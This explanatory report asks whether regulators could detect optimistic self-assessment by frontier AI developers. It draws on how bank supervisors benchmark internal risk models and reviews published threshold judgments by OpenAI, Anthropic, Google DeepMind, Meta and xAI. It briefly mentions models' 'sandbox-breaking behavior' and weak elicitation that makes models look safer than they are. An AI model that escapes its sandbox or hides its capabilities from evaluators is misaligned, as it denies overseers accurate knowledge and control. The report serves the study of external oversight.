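# Comparing AI developers' risk judgments to detect optimistic self-assessment

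## What is being compared, and why would a regulator compare it?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. They largely decide for themselves how dangerous their models are. Each company tests a new model, judges how likely or how severe a harm from it would be (a *risk judgment*), and then releases the model, restricts it or holds it back. Because the company also earns the revenue from a release, its risk judgments may suffer from *optimism*, a systematic tendency to judge risk lower than the evidence supports, even when the company acts in good faith.

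Bank supervisors face a similar problem. Large banks estimate the riskiness of their own loans, and a low estimate saves them money. One response is to give many banks the same list of loans and see whose estimates come out low. A regulator could likewise ask AI developers to assess the same model or evidence. Whether that would expose optimism depends on what the regulator compares and on what else could make two judgments differ.

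### How a developer assesses its own model

Suppose the danger is that a model could break into well-defended computer systems. Testers give it hacking tasks and try to bring out its full ability with good prompts, software tools and sometimes further training. This is called *elicitation*, and when it is weak, the model looks safer than it is. The developer then compares the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

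After assessing what the model can do, the developer judges how well its *safeguards* (training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests, and limits on who gets access) would hold up. It then draws a conclusion about the remaining risk and decides on release. The chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports follows roughly this order, covering the threat, the model's capabilities, the company's mitigations and the overall risk. Older industries follow a similar sequence, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) divides into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In the planning stage, an organisation settles how much risk it will accept.

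OpenAI publicly went through this process with its model Astra in 2026. In August, OpenAI said that preliminary tests were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI had made two different judgments about the same threshold, neither of them numerical.

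Release is the last of several such decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before customers can use it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These bodies add people who can object, but they all belong to the same organisation.

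### Why the judgment may come out low

A finding of high risk burdens the developer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also stopped deployment-focused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI described these steps as part of a wider tightening of standards. It would have avoided at least some of these burdens if it had found the risk to be low.

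Developers also write the thresholds they judge against, whereas a bank cannot rewrite the formula that sets its capital requirement. OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and said this clarified the threshold without changing much of its substance. There are innocent reasons for both revisions, since much of OpenAI's text dated from 2023 and readers had found Anthropic's wording unclear.

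Developers' incentive to judge their own models kindly is a reason to check their judgments, but it doesn't prove that those judgments are too optimistic. OpenAI declared Astra Critical to its own disadvantage, and later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A company that underestimates its model's risks may also be harmed by a resulting accident.

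A case from early 2026 shows how a developer can reach a reassuring judgment without intending to. Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), with access to unpublished material. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was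 45%.

At the start of the survey, staff read that it was a main input for ruling a stricter safety level in or out, and the question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants still gave a higher answer at first, and Anthropic went back to those five for clarification. One of them never answered the question directly, and the other 15 participants ended below 50%. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It objected that the framing and the selective follow-up could both push answers in the reassuring direction.

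METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish its claim. METR still agreed with the claim, because its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation supported it. So Anthropic was probably right, and the case is an example of insufficient evidence rather than a wrong answer.

A regulator with only the published report would have had trouble seeing this, because a careful developer assessing a safe model and an optimistic developer assessing a less safe one would both write "very low". METR learned the survey's exact questions from correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which governs these reports, provides for publishing them with some redactions and makes outside review an aim. Readers without such access have to trust that the reports are complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) was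 moderately reassured by the company's August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

Full access would fix only part of the problem. METR could say that one survey was weak, but not whether Anthropic reads weak evidence more generously than its competitors do, because no competitor had assessed the same material. A regulator needs at least one other developer's assessment of the same case, and preferably several, to make that comparison.

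### The parallel with bank capital

A bank lends money that comes mostly from depositors and other creditors. *Capital* is the owners' stake, meaning the value of the bank's assets minus what it owes. When a borrower fails to repay, the assets lose value and capital absorbs the loss. If losses exceed capital, the bank is insolvent, and deposit insurance and other public support may have to cover the shortfall. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) describes capital as the buffer that protects this safety net.

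A bank's owners have a reason to keep its capital buffer small. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, acknowledges in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) that banks want to minimise capital because this frees resources for profitable investments.

The required amount depends on *risk-weighted assets*, the bank's assets scaled by their estimated risk. In the Congressional Research Service's example, $100 of assets with a risk weight of 20% count as $20, so a bank facing a 6% requirement needs $1.20 of capital. The simplest system crudely fixes the weights by category. American rules give most corporate loans a weight of 100%, so a bank needs no more capital for a loan to a shaky company than for a loan to a solid one, and it earns more interest on the shaky loan. Supervisors wanted capital to follow risk more closely.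 Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, they began to let banks estimate risk with their own *internal models*, subject to supervisory approval. The current rules, which the BIS publishes, still allow this. Building such models is costly, and Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* (2018) estimated that only about 100 banks worldwide did it.

Two of the estimates matter most here. The *probability of default* (PD) is the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year. *Loss given default* (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank then expects to lose. Multiplied together with the amount outstanding, they give the expected loss:

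expected loss = PD × LGD × amount outstanding

The expected loss on a €100 million loan with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40% is €400,000 a year. The bank should cover this from interest and provisions, as an ordinary cost of lending. Capital covers losses in much worse years. The Basel formula converts the bank's average PD into a default rate for a very bad year, chosen so that losses should exceed capital plus provisions only about once in a thousand years. It then multiplies that rate by the LGD, subtracts the expected loss, and adjusts for the loan's remaining term.

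*Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022), in the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), tabulates results from this formula. Here are two of its values for a corporate loan with an LGD of 40% and a maturity of two and a half years, applied to €100 million. The last column uses the minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets from the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*.

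| Bank's estimate of PD | Risk weight | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 82.06% | €82.06 million | €6.56 million |
| 0.50% | 61.88% | €61.88 million | €4.95 million |

Halving its estimate saves the bank €1.61 million of capital, about a quarter, although nothing about the borrower has changed. A floor limits such savings by requiring total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. But the floor applies to the bank as a whole, so a low estimate on one loan still saves capital as long as the total stays above the floor.

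There is evidence that banks' estimates run low. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2014) used the staggered introduction of internal models in Germany to compare loans made under the old and new systems. The banks' regulatory estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The lower end of that range is as large as the gap between the two rows above. Loans made under the internal models had lower risk weights than the others but defaulted more often. Supervisors cannot tell from an average shortfall what anyone at the banks intended, but they have little need to know this.

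Money and Banking's remedy was for banks to regularly report their estimates for a range of hypothetical portfolios, and for supervisors to look closely at the models of any bank whose estimates were consistently well below the norm. Supervisors already run exercises like this.

An AI developer that judges its risk to be low can avoid safeguards and delays, much as a bank that estimates a low probability of default (PD) can hold less capital. The analogy is imperfect because capital changes smoothly with PD, whereas a developer's obligations jump at a capability threshold. A developer just below the threshold may have nothing extra to do, while one just above it may have months of work, so the temptation to judge risk as low should be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous. Banks can also test their estimates against the defaults that happen every year, but there is no similar record of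 catastrophes caused by AI.

### Policies, test scores and judgments

Most existing comparisons of AI developers cover something other than their risk judgments. A regulator could compare safety policies, meaning what each company promises to do and when. Anthropic built its original policy of September 2023 on commitments to adopt stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. Even an exemplary policy of this kind will never take effect if the company always finds that its models fall short of that level, and ranking policies by strictness will not reveal this.

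A regulator could also compare test scores, but these describe the model, and somebody still has to decide what they mean. In the Opus 4.6 case, most of the relevant tests were no longer informative, and the conclusion rested on what staff believed. Even an informative score doesn't show how much more the model could do with better elicitation, or whether success on a test would carry over to a real attack.

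To find optimism, a regulator has to compare the judgments that developers draw from evidence. A developer's interests can influence the step from "the model did this in testing" to "the risk is very low" without changing any test results. METR's review was a small example of such a comparison, in which two organisations looked at much the same evidence and disagreed about whether it supported a particular conclusion.

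### Why two judgments differ

One developer might report that its model is safely below a threshold for cyberattacks, while another says it cannot rule out that its own model has reached the threshold. The obvious explanation is that the second model is better at hacking. If so, both judgments may be correct, and the difference between them provides no information about optimism.

Or the two companies may have used different methods. One may have given its model more attempts at each task or better tools, or assumed a more skilled attacker. Ziosi and colleagues point to a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so several choices can be defensible. A gap that comes from such choices is a *methodological disagreement*. METR and Anthropic disagreed in this way about how to define the threat. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could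 speed up research to a dangerous degree well before that point, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while humans chose the direction. Someone who accepts METR's definition will judge the risk to be higher from the same test results.

The remaining possibility is that one company is less willing to see risk, so it interprets ambiguous results in its own favour or stops investigating once it has an answer it likes.

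A regulator can rule out the first explanation by giving every developer the same *reference case* to assess, which may be a model, a scenario or a file of evidence. The assumptions must also be the same, including who the attacker is, which tools and safeguards are in place, and what period is covered. A gap between two answers then cannot come from a difference between two models. The drawback is that a developer's judgment comes from people, who could assess a neutral case soberly but be lenient about a product they are about to sell. Banks have this problem to a lesser degree because the internal model that rates a hypothetical loan is generally the one that sets the bank's real capital, so the comparison should reveal a lenient model.

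Telling a difference in method from unwillingness is harder, because an optimistic developer can choose the lenient method and sincerely defend it. The "below 50%" box in Anthropic's survey could be careless or convenient design, and the survey alone isn't enough to tell which. Over many cases, honest differences of method should make a developer's judgments higher than its peers' on some and lower on others, for reasons it can explain. Optimism should lower them, especially where a high judgment would be against the developer's interests.

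## How do bank supervisors compare risk models?

Bank supervisors can gather many cases at once because large banks lend to many of the same borrowers. In a *hypothetical portfolio exercise*, supervisors collect the banks' estimates for a shared list of these borrowers and look at the *dispersion*, which is how far apart the estimates for each borrower are. Britain's Financial Services Authority ran such an exercise in 2009. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013) describes an international exercise that used data from June 2012.

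### How much of the variation came from the assets

Outside analysts had pointed out that some banks reported much lower average risk weights than others, and disagreed about the reasons. Among 67 banks the Committee examined, the averages ranged from 11% to 62%. A bank that lends mainly to governments should have a lower average than one that lends mainly to companies, even if both assess their risks honestly. Across the industry, the average risk weight was 48% for corporate loans and 3% for loans to governments.

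The Committee tried to remove this effect. It recalculated each bank's average using the industry's average risk weight for each class of asset, so that banks could differ only in their mix of assets. On one measure, the mix accounted for about half of the variation. Some of the rest also reflected real differences in risk, since one bank's corporate borrowers can be riskier than another's. The Committee tentatively concluded that, within each class, real risk and differences in practice mattered about equally. Overall, it attributed up to three quarters of the variation to real differences in the banks' assets.

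A supervisor who investigated the banks with the lowest averages would therefore spend much of the time on banks with safe assets. Some of the remaining variation arose because countries had implemented the Basel rules differently. To isolate the banks' own estimates, the Committee had to get them to assess the same borrowers.

### The common list of borrowers

Thirty-two banks from 13 jurisdictions took part: 17 from Europe, seven from North America, and eight from Asia and Australia. Their list of borrowers contained 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The Committee used a database of syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, to choose companies that at least four participants had lent to. Borrowers of these kinds rarely default, so banks have few past losses from which to estimate the risk.

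Each bank gave its PD for each borrower, and banks with permission to estimate LGD also gave an LGD for a bad economic period. The Committee did not specify a loan amount, but in most cases it told the banks to assume a senior unsecured loan, which has no collateral but ranks ahead of the borrower's subordinated debts. Without that instruction, one bank might have assumed a well-secured loan and another an unsecured one, and the difference in collateral would have justified different LGDs.

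Banks could answer only for borrowers to which they had a real exposure, so their answers were likely to be carefully made estimates that they actually used to calculate their capital. But the restriction may also bias the results, because a bank that considers a company a bad risk may decline to lend to it, and its high estimate then never enters the comparison.

The restriction also left gaps in the data. Most of the governments and banks on the list had estimates from more than half of the participants, but a few hundred companies had estimates from five or fewer. For much of its analysis, the Committee used only borrowers that at least four participants had assessed. It also dropped any borrower that a participant considered already in default.

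For each remaining borrower, the Committee calculated the risk weight implied by each bank's PD and LGD and took the middle value, or *peer median*. It then measured each bank's percentage deviation from that median. If the peer median for a company is 50% and one bank's risk weight is 40%, that bank's deviation is −20%. The Committee averaged each bank's deviations so that a single unusual estimate would have little effect, and did this separately for governments, banks and companies.

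### Similar rankings, different levels

The banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier. The Committee ranked the borrowers by each bank's PDs and again by the median PDs, and the two rankings generally matched well, especially for governments. A few banks were exceptions.

The banks agreed much less about how risky the borrowers were than about how to rank them. Two banks might both rank company A as safer than company B, but one might estimate their probabilities of default at 0.2% and 0.4% and the other at 0.4% and 0.8%. Required capital depends on these estimates, so the first bank would need less capital for both loans. Similarly, AI developers could agree on which of two models is more dangerous but disagree about whether either has reached a threshold. A regulator who asked them only to rank models would miss that disagreement.

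North American banks generally had above-average risk weights, while banks from Asia and Australia appeared at both ends of the scale. Some banks also tended to give lower PDs to borrowers from their own region. The Committee called this a degree of "home bias", but the exercise could not show whether those banks were lenient towards familiar borrowers or knew more about them.

### What the differences meant for capital

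A deviation in risk weights means little until it is turned into capital. The Committee asked what would happen to each bank's capital ratio (its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) if the bank used the peer medians instead of its own estimates. If *A* is the bank's risk-weighted assets in one class and *D* is its average deviation in that class, then

adjusted risk-weighted assets = A / (1 + D)

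Suppose a bank has €1,000 million of risk-weighted assets and €100 million of capital, a ratio of 10%. Loans to governments, banks and companies make up €400 million of the risk-weighted assets, close to the average share for the participants. The bank's risk weights on these loans are 20% below the peer median, so D = −0.20. At the median risk weights, the loans would count for €400 million / 0.80 = €500 million, because the 20% is a share of the median and not of the bank's own figure. Total risk-weighted assets would then be €1,100 million and the ratio 9.1%, so the bank's low estimates made its ratio look 0.9 percentage points better.

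If a bank's estimates were 20% above the median, its €400 million would instead fall to €333 million and its ratio would rise to 10.7%.

The Committee gave every bank a starting ratio of 10% and found that 22 of the 32 stayed within one percentage point of it. The largest fall was 2.2 points and the largest rise was 1.8. In the example above, the bank's ratio would fall by 2.2 points if its risk weights were about 41% below the median.

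Only two banks had ratios that fell by more than one point. The other eight banks outside the band were there because their estimates were unusually high. The exercise therefore found few banks with unusually low estimates, but it measured each bank against its peers, and most participants could have been too low together without any of them standing out. For loans to banks and companies, all but two participants had internal risk weights that were lower on average than the standard ones. Comparing the participants with each other could not show whether those lower weights were justified.

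The capital figures also rest on rough assumptions. The Committee had not collected loan sizes, because banks considered them sensitive, so it gave every borrower equal weight. It assumed that a bank's deviation on the list held for all its loans to governments, banks and companies, and that the rest of its business was average. When the Committee simulated other portfolios, the order of the banks stayed much the same, but the size of their deviations could change materially. A follow-up report, also titled *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016), weighted borrowers by how much banks lend at each level of risk. The extremes shrank to between 1 and 1.5 points, and most banks were within half a point of the benchmark. Supervisors could therefore be fairly confident about which banks were low, but much less confident about how much this affected their capital.

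### Where the disagreement came from

To find out which estimate was responsible, the Committee replaced each bank's PD for a borrower with the median and left the LGDs as they were. Then it did the reverse. The table shows the standard deviation of the banks' typical deviations from the peer median. A higher number means the banks were further apart.

| Type of borrower | Banks' own estimates | Same PD for all banks | Same LGD for all banks |
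|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110% | 57% | 31% |
| Banks | 43% | 31% | 24% |
| Companies | 22% | 16% | 14% |

For every type of borrower, removing the differences in loss given default (LGD) reduced the dispersion more than removing the differences in probability of default (PD). For many governments, the middle half of the banks' LGDs spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks used only a few LGD values for the whole list, and one bank's fixed value could be far from another's.

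Such gaps can greatly change the capital a bank needs because a loan's risk weight rises in proportion to its LGD. If one bank assumes it would lose 20% of a loan and another assumes 45%, the second needs 2.25 times as much capital, even if they agree on the chance of default. In the earlier corporate loan example, halving the PD from 1% to 0.5% reduced the required capital by only about a quarter.

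In the Committee's separate analysis of banks' whole portfolios, by contrast, PD mattered more than LGD for loans to companies and governments. The results probably differed because the common list contained mostly solid borrowers, whose PDs all lay in a narrow range that left little room for banks to disagree. A list with weaker companies might have shown more disagreement about PD, so the cases supervisors choose influence which disagreements they find.

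A team of supervisors then visited 12 of the banks, from nine jurisdictions, some with results above the medians and some below. Some of the banks had submitted faulty data, which the Committee corrected. The others had various explanations for their results. Many had estimated the risk of large companies partly from the defaults of small ones, because they had data on so few defaults by large companies. Some had adjusted their LGDs by expert judgment to make up for missing data. Two had built models on data that did not include the recent financial crisis, and their supervisors had already told them to redevelop those models.

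Among the 12 banks visited, models that relied more on staff judgment gave more varied results, but were not consistently more or less cautious. With so few banks, this is only weak evidence that relying on judgment doesn't bias risk estimates downwards, but it does show that thin data can produce a wide spread without optimism. The Committee warned that an outlying bank was not necessarily wrong, and that supervisors would have to investigate each case in detail.

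### Trading positions and retail loans

The Committee also ran two exercises on banks' trading books, the positions they hold in order to trade. The common cases were portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and related contracts. In the first exercise, which the Committee reported in January 2013, banks calculated the risk of 26 mostly simple portfolios over 20 trading days. The second used 42 portfolios, including some from the first and others that were more complicated. The Committee published the second exercise's results, from 17 banks in nine jurisdictions, that December in a further report titled *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013).

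The banks' results typically varied more for complex positions than for simple ones, as one would expect when a model has to represent more kinds of risk. They varied less for broad portfolios, because the peculiarities of single positions mattered less. Even so, the standard deviation of the implied capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the mean for the two most diversified portfolios.

In the second exercise, the Committee also tested how much of the dispersion in banks' *value-at-risk* came from a few technical choices. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on 1% of occasions. The Committee recalculated it for every bank using the same length of data, the same scaling method and the same way of reading off the percentile. The dispersion fell by about a third. The other two thirds came from differences in the histories of profits and losses that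 banks had computed for the same portfolios.

Some banks still held complicated bundles of securitised debt and hedges in their trading books, mostly from before 2008. The rules let them use a model to calculate the charge for these positions, but set a floor in case the model's result was too low. This safeguard proved unreliable. The floor varied between banks even more than the modelled charge did, because the participants had used other internal models to calculate it.

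One sign of convergence was that the banks' results for the model covering defaults and credit rating changes in the trading book were closer together in the second exercise than in the first. The Committee suggested that industry practice had matured. But the two samples were not quite alike, because the first included some models that banks used only for their own management, while supervisors had approved all the models in the second.

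Two international banks may both lend to the same large oil company, but they rarely lend to the same household or small business. Mortgages also differ between countries in their terms and in how easily the bank can recover the property. For its 2016 report on household and small-business loans, the Basel Committee therefore compared 35 banks' earlier estimates with what later happened to their own loans, instead of using a common list of borrowers.

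It converted the results into capital ratios on the same 10% scale as before. More than half of the banks stayed within one percentage point, but the most extreme differed by two to three points. Many of the outliers had just been through a bad period in their home markets, and most banks could supply only a few years of data. A bank whose estimates looked too low might therefore have been optimistic or unlucky. A common list of borrowers avoids this problem because every bank assesses the same borrower in the same economy, but supervisors can use one only where the banks' business overlaps.

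### The European Union's yearly exercise

The Basel exercises were occasional studies and gave no supervisor new powers. The EU made comparison a legal duty in 2013 through Article 78 of its Capital Requirements Directive, which covers "supervisory benchmarking". At least once a year, banks with permission to use internal models must report their models' results for common portfolios and explain their methods. Models of operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud and system failures, are exempt.

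The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that works with national supervisors, designs the portfolios and reporting forms used to compare banks' risk models. Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing the CRD IV ITS* (2024) explains that the EU has regularly amended the rules as supervisors' interests have shifted. For the 2025 round, the EBA clarified that banks must report, where available, the probabilities of default (PDs) and losses given default (LGDs) that relate to their margins of conservatism, meaning the extra caution they add to cover weaknesses in data or method. This detail is useful because two banks can reach the same final PD even if one starts with a high estimate and adds little margin while the other starts with a low estimate and adds a large one.

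Under the original text of Article 78, supervisors must investigate when a bank diverges significantly from most of its peers, or when banks' methods have so little in common that their results vary widely. Supervisors must take corrective action only if they can clearly identify that a bank's approach underestimates its required capital, and that differences in the underlying risks do not account for this. A bank whose estimates are higher than its peers' may have to explain why, but Article 78 does not require it to lower them.

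The article also limits how supervisors may correct a bank. Corrective action must not lead to standardisation or preferred methods, create wrong incentives, or cause herd behaviour. Without these limits, a supervisor might push every low bank up to the median. Banks would learn that the median was safe, and some would aim for it instead of making their own best estimate. Their estimates would then look alike whether or not they were right, and the next comparison would reveal less. The Basel Committee had a similar worry in 2013, when it considered publishing benchmark estimates. It said that banks must not mistake these for "safe harbours", and that reducing variation should not lead to a general decline in risk-weighted assets.

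Article 78 therefore tells supervisors to pay attention to unusually low as well as unusually high diversity. But the EU has also limited banks' choice of methods. In 2016, the European Banking Authority began a programme to harmonise how banks define default and estimate the probability of default and loss given default. Most of these changes were due by January 2022, but some banks did not expect to finish until 2026. These rules apply to all banks rather than correcting an outlier, though they also make banks' methods more alike.

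### Has the dispersion fallen?

The EBA (2026) published its latest results in June 2026, using data from the end of 2024. It also followed a stable group of banks in each asset class from 2015 to 2025. The banks' average PDs moved closer together for companies, for financial institutions and for retail loans secured by property. For the 40 banks in the corporate sample, the EBA reports that the interval containing 95% of the banks' averages narrowed from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, while the middle half of the banks remained about as spread out as before. LGDs showed no clear trend, or only a slight decline.

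The EBA suggests that the efforts of regulators and supervisors may have caused the narrowing. That is plausible, but these figures are each bank's average over its own loans, not its estimates for a common list. The averages would also have converged if the riskiest lenders had moved into safer business, without any change in the models.

The EBA checked whether differences in risk could explain the remaining dispersion. It grouped banks by their average default rate over ten years and compared the groups' PDs. PDs were generally higher in groups with higher default rates, but they overlapped widely between groups. The EBA concluded that underlying risk alone did not seem to justify the spread. It plans to look into other causes over the next few years, including differences in the length of banks' data and in their margins of conservatism.

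Supervisors can also compare a bank's own estimates with each other, which requires no peers. Banks estimate PD for their accounts as well as for capital, because it helps determine how much they set aside for bad loans, and a recent change in the law requires them to report the accounting figures under Article 78 too. The EBA divided each bank's accounting PD by the PD it used for capital. For corporate loans at banks that estimate both PD and LGD, the median ratio was 81%. Across all types of loan, the accounting PD was higher in about a quarter of cases. A supervisor might well ask these banks why they are more pessimistic in their accounts than in their capital calculations. The difference can be justified, because accounting estimates respond more quickly to the state of the economy, while capital estimates are meant to be stable over the business cycle.

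### What supervisors do with the results

The EBA also asked supervisors how they had used the data, and received questionnaires covering 87 banks. The most common response, at 49%, was that they had not used the results to identify new potential underestimation. The EBA said that in many cases supervisors were already dealing with the underestimation through existing measures or the harmonisation programme. Other responses described supplementary uses of the data.

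This could mean that the yearly comparison adds little. European supervisors approve banks' models before use and have inspected many of them, so they often know about a fault before the benchmarking data arrive. It could also mean that the comparison works as a cross-check, and that the 49% reflects how much supervisors had found by other means. Supervisors did find problems, judging around 10% to 13% of the estimates in several portfolios to be low without justification. An AI regulator would start without years of model inspections, and might learn more from its first comparison than bank supervisors now learn from theirs.

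There is less public evidence about what happens to individual banks after supervisors flag them. *EU banks punished over lowball credit risk estimates*, an article from the financial news service Risk.net, covers one EU round. Authorities judged that almost one in six of the banks had flawed credit risk models that underestimated their capital requirements. Seventeen banks faced follow-up inspections, and two of those were to receive capital add-ons, which are requirements beyond what a bank's own models produce. So supervisors do sometimes penalize banks with low estimates, but the figures do not show whether supervisors first learned of the problem at those two banks from the comparison or already suspected it.

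During visits for the Basel Committee's 2013 report, some banks said they had changed their models since submitting their data, in some cases because their home supervisors had followed up. In the Committee's 2016 study, some outlying banks appeared to have recalibrated their models with newer data, which brought them closer to the average. Outsiders cannot easily follow such cases over time because the EBA and the Basel Committee publish their results without naming the banks.

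## What can be compared between AI developers today?

The Basel Committee could compare banks' estimates because it had given every bank the same borrowers to assess. AI developers have no such common list. Each assesses its own models and publishes its conclusions, usually in a *system card*, a report on a model's tests and safeguards published around the time of the model's release. A regulator comparing developers in December 2026 would have to start from these reports.

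### The published judgments

Three risks come up often enough to compare across developers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's conclusions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI determined that both models met its Critical threshold for cyber and its lower High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra also met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, while Sol did not. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

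Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is open to vetted organisations and has looser ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the first of two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for version 5.2 in November, and also judged that the model had not crossed the company's AI research threshold.

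Google DeepMind measures its models against *critical capability levels*, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. It judged in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* that the model had reached none of them. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached the "alert threshold" for cyber, a warning mark below the critical level, but not the critical level itself. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the Gemini 4 models, which Google has since released.

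Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta applied it to a July model in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The last of the five developers, xAI, assessed an April model in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Developer and model | What the developer judges | Biological and chemical | Cyber | AI research automation |
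|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Capability, with safeguards assessed separately | High threshold met | Critical threshold met | High threshold met |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | The version with looser safeguards | CB-1 reached; below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Strongest model it has released; no threshold given | Risk "low" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (cyber: Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Capability in the absence of safeguards | Critical level not reached | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Critical level not reached |
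| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Risk both before and after safeguards | "High risk" before, "moderate or lower" after | "High risk" before, "moderate or lower" after | No separate category; loss of control "moderate or lower" |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Dual-use capabilities, and behaviour | Test results | Test results | Not one of the capabilities assessed |

The largest apparent disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI research, may come from their using different standards. OpenAI judged that its model had met its High threshold, which the 2025 version of its framework sets at the point where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic called the risk from its model low because the model remained well below the capability of Anthropic's researchers and engineers and was speeding up research no faster than current trends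 would predict. METR's outside tests were consistent with those reasons. A model could be an excellent assistant to researchers without being able to replace them well, so both companies could be right even if their models were identical.

The developers publish many cyber results, but from different tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal OpenAI test on flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a set of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Anthropic's figure is higher because its model had to find a known flaw, while OpenAI's had to exploit one, so the two figures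 don't show which model is better at hacking.

A developer has to use judgment even when interpreting its own scores. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI still rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. A company that wanted a lower rating could have cited the 15 unsolved challenges.

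### One risk, line by line

Biology and chemistry should be the easiest of the three risks to compare, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use a lower and a higher threshold and both place their newest models between the two. Even so, five differences make it hard for a regulator to compare OpenAI's judgment of GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds nearly match. Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's High level in the 2025 version of its framework concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. The upper thresholds differ more. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that carries out the whole process without human help. Anthropic's CB-2 covers a model that replaces the expert. A model that greatly helped a skilled virologist but could not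 do the virologist's job might therefore be above OpenAI's threshold and below Anthropic's.

Anthropic has also changed its CB-2 threshold, at least in its wording. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' policies, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. The company believed that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also work for the new one. It may be right, but an outsider tracking Anthropic's judgments through 2026 has to accept the company's own view that the two versions are equivalent.

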